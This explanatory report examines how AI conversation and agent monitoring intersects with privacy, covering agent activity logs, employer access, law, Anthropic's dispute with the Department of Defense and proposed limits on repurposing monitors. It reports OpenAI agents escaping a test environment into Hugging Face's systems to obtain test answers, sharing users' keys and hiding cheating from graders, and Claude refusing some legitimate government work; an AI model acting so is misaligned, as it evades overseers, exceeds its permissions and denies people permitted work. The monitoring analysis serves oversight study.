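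Apple's defenders could reply that the company already had the keys to most photos in iCloud, so a government that wanted to find strike posters could have ordered it to search its own servers without a scanner on the phone. This was a good answer for uploaded photos in 2021. It would have been weaker if Apple had later encrypted the photos so that it could not read them, because the scanner would then have been the only way to search them.

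Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, when it also began letting users encrypt their iCloud photos with keys that Apple does not hold. In 2023 it told a child-safety campaign group that scanning for one type of content could lead to mass surveillance, largely the argument its critics had made. Campaigners for abused children had reason to be disappointed, because the risk of misuse by others had led Apple to give up a tool that might have found real victims.

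An AI company that could not read its users' conversations could face a similar choice. It might put a classifier on each user's phone to check prompts before they are encrypted. If the classifier blocked a request for a nerve-agent recipe without reporting it, there would be little risk of surveillance, but the user could try again repeatedly. If it reported the user instead, it would be a text version of Apple's scanner. Attackers could also take the classifier apart, because it would run on their own phones. Researchers extracted Apple's fingerprinting software from its operating system within two weeks of the 2021 announcement and soon made unrelated pictures with matching fingerprints.

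### Making a target list harder to change

Kulshrestha and Mayer, who had worked on the Princeton system, later looked for ways to reduce the danger. Their 2023 paper with Sarah Scheffler, *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, described three cryptographic additions to a scanner like Apple's. The first would let the company prove that particular outside groups had approved the list. The second would let it prove that a particular lawful picture was not on the list, without revealing the list's contents. The third would ensure that users eventually found out if their photos had triggered a false match.

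A union could use the second addition to check whether its strike poster was a target, but it would have to know which picture to ask about. A government could target a photo of the march that the union had never seen. The first addition depends on the outside groups, which a determined government might pressure or replace.

These methods work for lists because a picture is either on a list or not. Nobody can prove as clearly that a language classifier ignores a subject such as a strike, since people can write about it in too many ways to test them all. The nearest equivalent would combine a trusted execution environment with public tests. Unions, newspapers and opposition parties would submit sentences, and the company would have to show how the exact version in use scored them. These tests would probably reveal a broad ban on discussing strikes, but they might miss a rule aimed at one organiser's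 nickname.

Any such check on changes to the monitoring would also slow down honest ones. If a developer had to publish each new classifier a week before using it, critics would have time to discover that it flagged union members, for example. But if someone found a new way to get weapons instructions out of the model, the developer would have to wait a week before using a new classifier to block it. An exception for emergencies would remove that delay, but it would also give a government that wanted to add a target a reason to declare an emergency.

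A government can also demand access that the whole design is meant to prevent. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering new British customers the option of encrypting their iCloud photos and backups with keys that Apple does not hold. According to press reports, the British government had secretly ordered the company to provide access to encrypted data. British users could see that they had lost this protection, whereas a company that can already read its users' data could obey a secret order without changing anything they would notice.

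## Whether watching AI agents means watching people

Apple's scanner and Anthropic's Clio both examine material that people wrote or saved, whereas monitors on AI agents look for misbehaving software. A developer can largely monitor an agent closely without also monitoring people while the agent works on test problems in a sealed-off computer, but this is much harder once the agent is answering somebody's email.

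### What an agent's log reveals

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an activity log as a record of everything that goes into and comes out of an agent. It includes the user's instructions, the web pages and other material the agent reads, and the agent's chain of thought, which is the text the model writes as it works through a task. It also includes tool calls, which are requests to other software to do something, such as search a calendar or send a message. Agents that operate a browser may leave images too. Magic Mirror Security's *ChatGPT browser assistants FAQs* notes that ChatGPT's agent may take screenshots of its browser window, though not while the user is entering sensitive information.

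Suppose Ines works in the accounts office of a furniture company. One morning she tells an agent to clear her inbox, answer what it can and ask her about the rest. The table shows part of what the agent's log could contain by evening.

| What the agent did | What the log reveals about Ines | What it reveals about others |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted 90 unread emails by urgency | Whom she deals with, and whose messages she has been ignoring | The text of every email, including a customer's bank details |
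| Moved a supplier's call that clashed with a hospital visit | The date of her appointment and the department she is visiting | When the supplier's sales manager is on holiday |
| Opened a colleague's sick note to find out who could check the invoices | She will be covering the colleague's work | The colleague's diagnosis |
| Drafted a polite refusal to a union organiser, which Ines replaced with "yes, I'll come" | She is interested in the union | The organiser's name and the 11 other people invited |
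| Took screenshots while booking her train | Her home station and where she is going | The name of the friend travelling with her |

Ines may have typed only 30 words all day. Most of the log is messages from other people, who never agreed to let an AI system read them.

Ines's employer already had her emails on its mail server. The agent's log adds the order in which she dealt with them, the drafts she rejected and what she wrote instead. The agent's reasoning may also include guesses about her. For example, the agent might write that Ines has put off answering her manager three times and may be avoiding him, when she had walked to his office to talk. That guess isn't in any of her emails, and a manager who read it later might take it for a fact.

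Agents also copy secrets they come across into their logs. *Soei* (2026) examined 45 sessions from one software developer's agents and found text that looked like a password or access key in 1,326 records, spread across 16 of the sessions. Only 44 of those records were prompts the developer had written, and the rest were the agents' own messages and commands. The total overstates the problem, since the 208 most certain matches were five keys repeated many times.

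### Why developers are watching agents more closely

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to a test of their hacking ability. The agents also got into other outside systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

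OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, sets the goal of monitoring models' reasoning in "all workloads where the model is connected to tools". The monitors check reasoning, tool calls and sequences of actions for signs of deception, sabotage, data theft and similar behaviour. OpenAI wants its staff to hear of a worrying case within 30 minutes. It expects the staff on call to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

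OpenAI has a good reason to monitor its agents' reasoning as well as their actions. Some agents tried to hide their cheating from the software that graded them, but wrote openly about doing so in their reasoning. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though it made this claim about its own system after it knew what had happened. A security tool had alerted the company on 27 June, Axios reports, and OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs, a failure that collecting more data would not have fixed.

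The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also wants companies to check an agent's whole sequence of actions, for the same reason that developers look beyond single chat messages. Even Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has suggested that organisations may need a separate system to read agents' logs and intervene, according to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026).

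So far, the expansion OpenAI describes covers training, testing and its own employees' use of coding agents. Training and testing involve few people's private affairs, though the Hugging Face agents did find working access keys belonging to 14 users and share them with one another. Monitoring the coding agents means watching OpenAI's staff at work. OpenAI's stated goal, taken literally, would also cover agents like the one Ines used, because an agent that handles email is connected to tools.

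### Chan and colleagues' proposals

Two years before the breach, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) set out three ways for society to learn who uses AI agents, and where, why and how.

An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's messages or requests that shows the recipient they are dealing with an AI system. It could be a general label or identify one particular agent. It could also come with an "agent card" that lists, for example, the agent's tools, goals and user. If several people reported an agent for a financial scam, a regulator could use the card to find the company running the agent and ask for an investigation. But if Ines's agent used the same unique identifier everywhere, the travel site, the supplier and the hospital could combine their records of her.

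Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen and may block them. Chan and colleagues stress that it doesn't require anyone to keep a log, and the same is true of a classifier that reads live chats. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit, because the software has to decide immediately.

Activity logs let investigators work out afterwards what went wrong. They are most useful for harm that builds up slowly, such as a hiring agent's bias against some applicants. Chan and colleagues think that investigating such harm may require keeping some logs long after the agent stops running. In the hiring example, a company would have to keep rejected applicants' details for years to find out whether the agent had treated them unfairly.

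Chan and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring agents can conflict with privacy. If agents take over many human activities, they write, information about agents may be "tantamount to information about the users of those agents". Agents may even be easier to monitor than people, because one company runs the agent and sees everything it does. They warn that governments and companies could abuse this monitoring for surveillance. They want the amount of data collected to depend on how risky the agent's work is. Investigators could get statistics or records without names where those are enough, and would have to show a compelling need to see a named user's log. Another option is a data trust, in which users or their representatives decide who may see the data.

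These measures would miss people who run agents on rented servers or their own computers. Chan and colleagues consider two ways to reach them. Companies that rent out computing power could look for customers running agents on a large scale and ask for proof that those customers monitor their agents. Banks, websites and other services could turn away agents without an approved identifier.

Monitoring agents through cloud providers and requiring agents to be certified would both give a few companies a lot of power. Chan and colleagues admit that so few firms dominate cloud computing that monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. If useful services accepted only certified agents, people would have to use those agents even if the companies providing them kept excessive logs or supported the user's language badly. For example, a bank could refuse to deal with an agent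 that a customer ran at home to keep her email private.

Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards and a free way to certify identifiers, modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates. Services could also require identifiers only for dangerous work, such as handling pathogens. Chan and colleagues do not recommend adopting any of the three measures immediately, and say researchers should first learn how to limit the harm.

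Later work has dealt more with what the logs should contain. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes that companies remove sensitive details from logs before including them in incident reports. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found that many logs help developers reproduce a fault but do little for the person affected by it. For example, a log may show that an agent sent a message but not whose request authorised the recipient. The paper argues that keeping everything would not solve this, because it would expose workers' actions and private records to people who do not need them.

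### What employers can see

A company that gives its staff AI agents can usually get its own logs, separate from any the AI developer keeps. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) says business customers can get "traces for every run of every agent". The exported logs include messages the agent wrote, its requests to connected apps and what it read from or saved to its memory.

Anthropic gives employers less data by default. Its *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains how a company can collect records from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. In current desktop versions, the records leave out the text of prompts and answers unless the company chooses to include it. They always include the employee's email address and the locations of connected folders, and they show whether the employee approved or rejected each action. A folder name like "Complaint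 about Paul" reveals a lot even if nobody can open the folder. The company can also use another service to link every session to an individual user.

Microsoft advises customers of Agent 365, its system for managing agents, to "Audit an agent instance as you would a user". Customers can monitor agents with the same tools that look for data leaks and harassment by employees. The page that lists an agent's risky activities also names its owner, so investigating an alert about an agent leads directly to a person. Microsoft hides usernames behind pseudonyms in some of these tools and restricts who can use them. Microsoft says it keeps audit logs for its Copilot assistant for 180 days by default.

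Some employers already consider AI use when they evaluate staff. Hindustan Times' *Tech firms aren’t just encouraging workers to use AI. They’re enforcing It* reports that managers at Amazon Web Services can see engineers' use of AI tools on a dashboard and consider that use in promotions, though not in performance reviews. Google has begun to count AI use in some engineers' reviews. Accenture has linked AI use to promotion, according to IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* (2026), while Meta says it assesses the results of using AI rather than the amount.

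Neither article says that these employers rely on security logs. But once a company can link each agent session to an employee, it can easily count the sessions, and it may be tempted to read their contents. Counting sessions is also a poor way to measure work, because an employee who runs agents pointlessly would score higher than a colleague who solved the problem by phone.

Illingworth (2026) wrote in September that nobody had yet shown an employer disciplining someone for what they typed into a company AI tool (*Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*). This is somewhat reassuring, but a dismissed employee might never learn what her manager had read. Former Meta employees claim in a lawsuit that the company used internal AI systems when it laid off staff. Meta says people make those decisions, according to Hindustan Times' *How to Outsmart AI When It's Tracking Your Workday*.

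### What the law says about using the logs at work

American employers may generally monitor their own computer systems, and many states do not require them to tell staff, though New York requires written notice. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who organise or discuss their pay. Ines's employer would therefore break American law if it searched agent logs for union supporters to punish, but she might struggle to prove that anyone had searched.

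European employees have more protection. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a lawful reason to process the data in an agent's log and must tell staff what it collects. If the log is kept to catch malfunctioning agents, the GDPR's rule on purpose limitation makes it hard to justify using it to rank the people who use those agents. Health details and union membership get extra protection, and Ines's log contains both. The GDPR also covers the customer and the colleague with the sick note, who can ask the company for a copy of what it holds about them. It restricts important decisions made by software alone, so an employer could not simply let a program dismiss the employee with the worst log.

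In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's private messages on a work account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they had not checked whether the company had told him in advance how far its monitoring went. An employer that tells staff it monitors "AI agents" may therefore not have told them enough if the logs also contain staff messages. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, a body elected by staff, before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance.

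The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, though the main duties for such systems do not apply yet. A company that only checks agents for faults could argue that it is not evaluating workers. That argument would fail if managers began using the results in performance reviews.

The ICO published its early thinking on agents in January 2026. Burges Salmon's *ICO tech futures report* says the ICO expects that using them will very likely create a high risk to people's information, so organisations should assess the effects on privacy first. The ICO's report is expressly not guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI* points out, so employers cannot treat it as rules.

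### Records of machines or records of people

People who see agent logs as machine records can point out that an agent, unlike a human assistant, has no privacy to lose. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to record their own activities in detail, arguably making them easier to understand than human agents. Logs can also protect employees. If the agent sent the customer's bank details to the wrong address, its log might prove that Ines had not told it to.

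The opposite view is that agent logs are the most complete records of people yet made. A browser maker does not normally need to know what its users do on a page, but an agent must be able to read a request to carry it out. *PromptPET* (2026) adds that an agent works better the more its user reveals. It describes agents as a far richer source for profiling people than earlier platforms, and one that covers a longer period.

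"Most complete" is probably an exaggeration for now, because a phone can record where its owner sleeps, while an agent can access only what somebody has connected it to. But few other records combine a person's email, calendar, files and purchases with a running explanation of what she seems to want. "Most complete" will become more accurate as people hand more of their work to agents.

Both views are right about some logs. The log of an agent fixing a program is mostly about software, while Ines's log is mostly about people. Developers and employers should therefore treat a log according to what the agent could access. If they treated every log as a technical record because the monitoring is meant to detect faulty machines, the sick note would get no more protection than an error message.

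### Ways to watch agents and see less of people

A monitor can check an agent's actions without reading any content. A simple rule could stop Ines's agent from deleting a folder, emailing 50 outsiders at once or spending more than €500 without her approval. Such a rule would miss a lie in a single email, and it would not use the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI finds so useful. A developer could instead have software read the reasoning as the agent writes it and store only an alert. Investigators would then have less evidence, as they do when a chatbot keeps no logs.

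Companies can also store content separately from the record of actions. Under an older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, part of a widely used logging standard, tools that capture prompts must let people turn this off, partly for privacy. The standard also lets a company keep the text elsewhere and put only a link in the log, according to TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader*. An engineer could then see that the agent opened a document at 11.30 without being able to read the sick note. TinyFish thinks this is enough for fixing faults but not for holding anyone accountable, because the standard has no field for recording a person's approval of a particular action.

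Redaction removes sensitive details and keeps the rest. *Soei* filtered its log before storing anything, and no text that looked like passwords or keys remained. But passwords have recognisable patterns that details such as a colleague's illness lack. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a study of why groups of agents fail, avoided real users' logs by running agents on public test problems, then filtered out personal details and checked each log by hand. Checking by hand was feasible for a collection of 220 logs, as *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) counts them, but it would not be for a company whose agents produce thousands a day.

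Limiting what the agent can open is the most dependable measure, because a log cannot contain a file the agent never read. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends giving agents as little access as possible for security reasons, and in Agent 365 an agent can use a file only after somebody shares it with the agent. If Ines's agent had no access to staff records, the sick note would not be in the log, but she would have to find out herself who could check the invoices.

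## Who controls the monitoring systems, and what limits have been proposed

Ines's employer decides which files her agent can open, and it can change that decision at any time. OpenAI and Anthropic can also loosen most of the limits they have placed on their own monitoring. The table shows who holds the main powers in four situations. It draws on the two companies' published policies. For governments, it relies mostly on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which settled one part of a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense.

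| Question | Developer serving the public | Business customer that stores its own monitoring data | Government running a model on its own systems | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the monitoring policy? | The developer | The developer decides what triggers its alerts; the customer may add rules for its own staff | The monitor's supplier, or the government if it runs its own | The auditor can only comment on it |
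| Who can change it? | The developer | The developer for its alerts, the customer for its own rules | Whoever controls the software | The auditor cannot |
| Who reads the logs? | Authorised staff and contractors | The customer's staff | The government and its contractors | The auditor, if the developer agrees |
| Who can order a search? | The developer's managers, and courts or agencies with legal power | The customer's managers, and courts | Officials, within the laws that bind them | The auditor can only ask for one |
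| Who checks any of this? | The developer, and regulators where they have the power | The customer, and regulators where they have the power | Inspectors general, legislators and courts | The client, or a regulator if the law provides for one |
| What can a user appeal? | A ban, to the developer | A decision by the employer, to the employer or a court | Usually nothing, because people rarely learn that the system processed their data | Nothing, because the auditor cannot reverse a ban |

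A developer that serves the public holds nearly all of these powers. OpenAI, for example, writes the detailed rules, employs the reviewers and decides the appeals. Tomas can appeal a ban, but he can't appeal a flag, a referral or a reviewer's decision to read his chats, and he would probably never hear about any of them. Europeans have a little more protection, because a company must give reasons for suspending someone if the Digital Services Act covers its chatbot.

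When a business customer stores the monitoring data, control shifts from the developer to the employer. This suits a bank that wants to protect trade secrets better than it suits Ines, who may want to keep her log from her manager more than from anyone else.

When a government runs a model on its own systems, the developer may have no oversight of how the model is used. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security agencies, has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score but, unlike the safeguards on the commercial version, cannot block anything. Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts. Its ban on using Claude Gov for mass surveillance of Americans was therefore only a contract term, and the company could not have found out by itself whether the Department had broken it.

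Auditors depend on what the developer shows them. The specialists who attacked Clio for Anthropic, for example, saw only finished summaries.

### Anthropic's refusal to permit mass surveillance

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Their version of the usage policy allowed many uses that the public version did not, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

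Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended refusing a lawful use by arguing in emails to the Department that AI changes what surveillance can do in ways that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may be able to buy location records from a data broker without a warrant, and an AI system could then use them to work out where millions of people pray or protest. In a brief supporting Anthropic, two civil-liberties groups described how much data the Department and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

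The Department thought that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that otherwise the Department would label the company a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other treats it as essential.

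Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, including non-military business. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

The government's case is partly persuasive, because people can die if software refuses an order in the middle of an operation. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Claude had already refused some legitimate government work in 2025, when it turned down some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic then helped fix the problem.

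### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic won its California lawsuit over one of the two laws and the wider ban, but lost its Washington lawsuit over the other law.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. The law at issue covers sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no basis for treating Anthropic as one. The government set out its whole rationale in a four-page memo, where it claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once the Department has installed it, and the government stopped relying on the claim. The day after the designation, the memo's author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that they were "very close here" to agreeing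 on a contract. Lin left the Department free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system. The majority concluded that the government did not have to show hostile intent, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the judges noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. They also found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. The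 dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that this law, too, required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The two courts interpreted different laws, so both interpretations could be right. Their accounts of why the government acted are harder to reconcile. Lin's account has more support in the published evidence, since Michael complained in his memo that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

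As a result, one designation is in force and a permanent injunction blocks the other, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The Department can order contractors to remove Claude from the work they do for it. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant this one because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

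Anthropic has shown that a large company can refuse a state and survive, at least where courts are independent. It told the California court that if the measures returned, its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients would fall by 50% to 100%, and the government did not rebut this. The threat of such losses might have made a smaller company give in immediately.

The Department could still get AI from other companies after the refusal. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI signed a contract with the Department at about the same time. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, writing on Windows on Theory, says both sides understand that its models will not be used for domestic mass surveillance, including through data that the government buys. He adds that the contract does not rule out mass surveillance of foreigners. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety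 theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. This is weak evidence about the safeguards because he runs a competitor and was writing on the day the government cut his company off.

### What the dispute means for monitoring systems

The dispute was about how the Department could use Claude. In the facts the California court set out, nobody asked Anthropic to hand over customers' conversations or change what its classifiers flag, so the dispute is only indirect evidence about whether a developer could refuse to repurpose its monitoring.

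A government could, however, apply the same commercial pressure. Suppose officials asked a developer to flag users who were organising strikes, and hinted that it could lose federal contracts if it refused. The supply-chain law would give officials little leverage, since it deals with the security of what agencies buy, and they are not buying a log of the public's chats. The law would be much more useful to them if a developer insisted on monitoring the government's own use of a model and blocking mass surveillance, because officials could call the monitor a restriction that threatens their operations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that the ruling "opens the door to more aggressive moves" against disfavoured contractors.

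The court cases also show that a developer may have to choose between being trusted by the Department and being able to monitor how its model is used. Anthropic won in California partly because it could neither watch nor alter Claude on the Department's systems. To enforce a ban on surveillance, a developer would need the kind of access that the Department said it feared. OpenAI chose more access. According to Barak, its contract lets it run its own safety systems and station its engineers with the Department. This should make it harder to break the ban unnoticed, but the work is classified, and Barak concedes that abuse is much harder to detect in such settings. An engineer who saw the model searching Americans' messages could tell her managers, but telling a newspaper might be a crime.

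Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the government could use the act to force a developer to drop a restriction or, by extension, to adopt a new monitoring policy.

### Eleven proposed limits

A monitoring system can be repurposed in four ways: by retargeting it, giving its data to someone new, using the data for a new purpose, or lowering the threshold for action. Most proposed limits block only one or two of these.

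| Limit | Who proposes or already uses it | What it mainly blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation and narrow harm lists | de Mello Barreto; European law | New purposes and retargeting |
| Deletion deadlines | de Mello Barreto; EFF | New users of old data |
| A warrant for access | EFF | New users in government |
| Separate safety and commercial teams | Banks, for other kinds of secret | New purposes inside the company |
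| Approval by several parties | Bostrom; Apple, for its photo scanner | New users and retargeting |
| Tamper-evident records of every query | Anthropic, in part | Secret browsing |
| Published policies with notice of changes | Civil-liberties groups | Retargeting and lower thresholds |
| Independent audits | Ball and Hackemann; de Mello Barreto | All four, if the auditor looks for them |
| Transparency reports | EFF | Growing government access |
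| Public tests for censorship | Researchers who test chatbots | Retargeting that changes answers |
| Competition among models | Ball and Hackemann | Any form that users can see and escape |

### Limits on what anyone may do with the records

De Mello Barreto's short list of catastrophic dangers would limit both what the software looks for and what the police may do with the results. A parliament could lengthen the list later, but it would have to do so in public. The more immediate weakness is that an officer who may not use a chat about drugs as evidence can still treat it as a tip and find other evidence. Reuters reported in 2013 that American drug agents had done something similar with leads from intelligence intercepts, and that they were trained to conceal where the leads came from. A rule limiting how police use the results therefore needs a penalty, such as having a judge throw out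 all evidence that the tip led to.

Deletion deadlines limit misuse without relying on anyone's goodwill, because nobody can misuse a deleted log. But courts can suspend these deadlines, as the copyright case against OpenAI showed, and companies keep flagged chats for longer. Anthropic may also train its safety models on flagged conversations, and deleting a conversation does not remove what a model learned from it. With shorter deadlines, investigators would lose records of the early stages of an attack prepared over several months.

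A warrant requirement means that police need a judge's approval to see the logs. It does not restrict the company, which can read its own records and, within limits, report what it finds. It also depends on whoever runs the system to enforce it. In Mali, the operator of Lakana 360 had the software stop checking for warrants.

### Limits inside the company

An AI developer could bar its safety investigators from sharing conversations with people who sell products or study competitors, much as a bank keeps the staff who know about a coming merger away from the staff who trade shares. Twitter shows why this might be needed. It asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then let advertisers use them to target those users, and in 2022 it paid a $150 million penalty. But safety and product work overlap at an AI company, because engineers need failed conversations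 both to make a model safer and to make it more useful. The barrier also would not restrict the chief executive, who runs both teams.

Bostrom suggested that a surveillance system should work only with the permission of several independent parties. Cryptographers can enforce this by splitting a key into, say, five parts, any three of which will unlock the records. One dishonest employee with a single part could not open them. A government could still order all five holders to cooperate if they lived in its territory, so some would have to live abroad.

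Getting other people's permission also takes time. According to Michael, Anthropic told the Department that the Department would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. He cited this as evidence that the company wanted a role in military decisions. Police searching for a kidnapped child would similarly object to the delay if they needed approval from three key holders in different time zones.

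A tamper-evident log makes it hard to hide a past search. Each entry includes a fingerprint computed from its own contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If an employee deletes the entry showing that he looked up his former wife, every later fingerprint stops matching. The company must also regularly give the newest fingerprint to outsiders, or it could quietly rebuild the whole chain. Anthropic says that reviewers who open certain business data cannot alter the log of what they opened, but the company itself might still be able to.

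An employee can enter a false reason in a record of searches, such as "fraud check" for a search that had nothing to do with fraud. The record also would not show that the system had been retargeted unless it covered changes to the monitoring policy as well as searches.

### Limits that outsiders can check

Under the Santa Clara Principles, which civil-liberties groups and academics first published in 2018, internet companies should publish clear rules and tell users which rule they broke. For AI monitoring, this would mean publishing what the system flags, how serious a case must be before the company calls the police, and any changes to either. OpenAI loosened its criteria for police referrals months before it told the public, and a rule requiring notice would have prevented that delay.

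Companies can fairly object that attackers would study a detailed policy. They could publish the subjects and thresholds but keep the examples secret. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full policy, so that outsiders could tell when it changed without reading it. But the wording of a policy against "extremism" could stay the same for ten years while reviewers came to apply it to different people.

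Ball and Hackemann want better audits, and de Mello Barreto suggests independent oversight boards. An auditor can examine things that the public should not see, such as the secret examples. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, and small samples miss rare abuses. If reviewers open 100,000 conversations in a year, 20 of them improperly, an auditor who checks 500 at random has about a 90% chance of finding none of the 20. Barak's suggestion that AI could oversee surveillance would help because software could check all 100,000, although someone would have to audit the software.

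Transparency reports count requests, referrals and bans. They can show a steep rise, as OpenAI's have, but a total that leaves out countries and reasons could hide a small campaign against protesters. A breakdown by country, type of threat and outcome would be far more useful, although very small counts might identify someone.

Anyone can run public tests for censorship without the developer's permission, by repeatedly asking models the same political questions and comparing the answers over time and between companies. These tests examine only the models' answers, so they wouldn't detect a company that flagged every question about a strike but answered them all normally. They might also miss a censorship rule that lasted only a week, if it was added and removed between two tests.

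Competition limits the damage that any one company can do. If one chatbot avoids a subject, people can ask another. Ball and Hackemann want many competing models partly for this reason, and they also want public education and more reflection by researchers on how others could use their work. But switching chatbots does not erase the first company's logs, and one national law can bind every company in the market. Governments can also switch companies. Competition helped the Department in its dispute with Anthropic, because another supplier was available within days.

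### Whether the oversight of 2026 covers monitoring data

Governments and companies set up or announced several kinds of AI oversight in 2026, but these mostly concern whether models are dangerous and say little about what companies do with the conversations they read.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The auditor could reasonably ask who opens users' conversations and why, but because the accord is voluntary, a company could probably keep that question out of the auditor's instructions. The accord is also with the government, one of the parties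 most likely to want the data.

Earlier that month, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The commitment was part of a plan to slow the development of dangerous AI, so the evaluators' main job is to judge models. They might notice misuse of the logs while working there. But if they investigate incidents, they may need to read conversations, which would give another group of people access to them.

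State safety laws have a similar focus. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also concerns very large harms from advanced models. SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law. An engineer who found her company flagging union members would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking but not reports of lawful conduct she finds alarming.

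California's privacy law addresses the problem more directly by restricting companies from using personal information in ways incompatible with the reason they collected it. New rules also require many large companies to have regular cybersecurity audits, with the first reports due in 2028. These audits should examine whether unauthorised people can get into monitoring logs, but they are not designed to judge what authorised staff look for there. Californians can generally sue under this law only over data breaches, so they would depend on state officials to act on other misuse.

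In Europe, the AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test those models, reduce their serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act also bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban probably doesn't cover a classifier that flags a written threat for a person to review, but it might stop a developer from scoring users as likely criminals because they seemed angry or lonely.

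The GDPR applies to monitoring data because a log of someone's conversations is personal data, whatever the company's reason for keeping it. Europeans who suspect that a developer has flagged them can ask for a copy of the data it holds on them, though the company may withhold some of it. Regulators can inspect the company, order it to stop using the data and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Italy's regulator used such powers in 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month.

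The GDPR is much weaker against governments. It does not cover national security, and separate rules apply to the police. A member state can also pass a law limiting GDPR rights for reasons such as public security, if the limits are necessary and proportionate. A regulator could therefore stop OpenAI from selling its abuse logs to Tomas's former employer, but might have no authority to intervene if an intelligence agency lawfully demanded the same logs.
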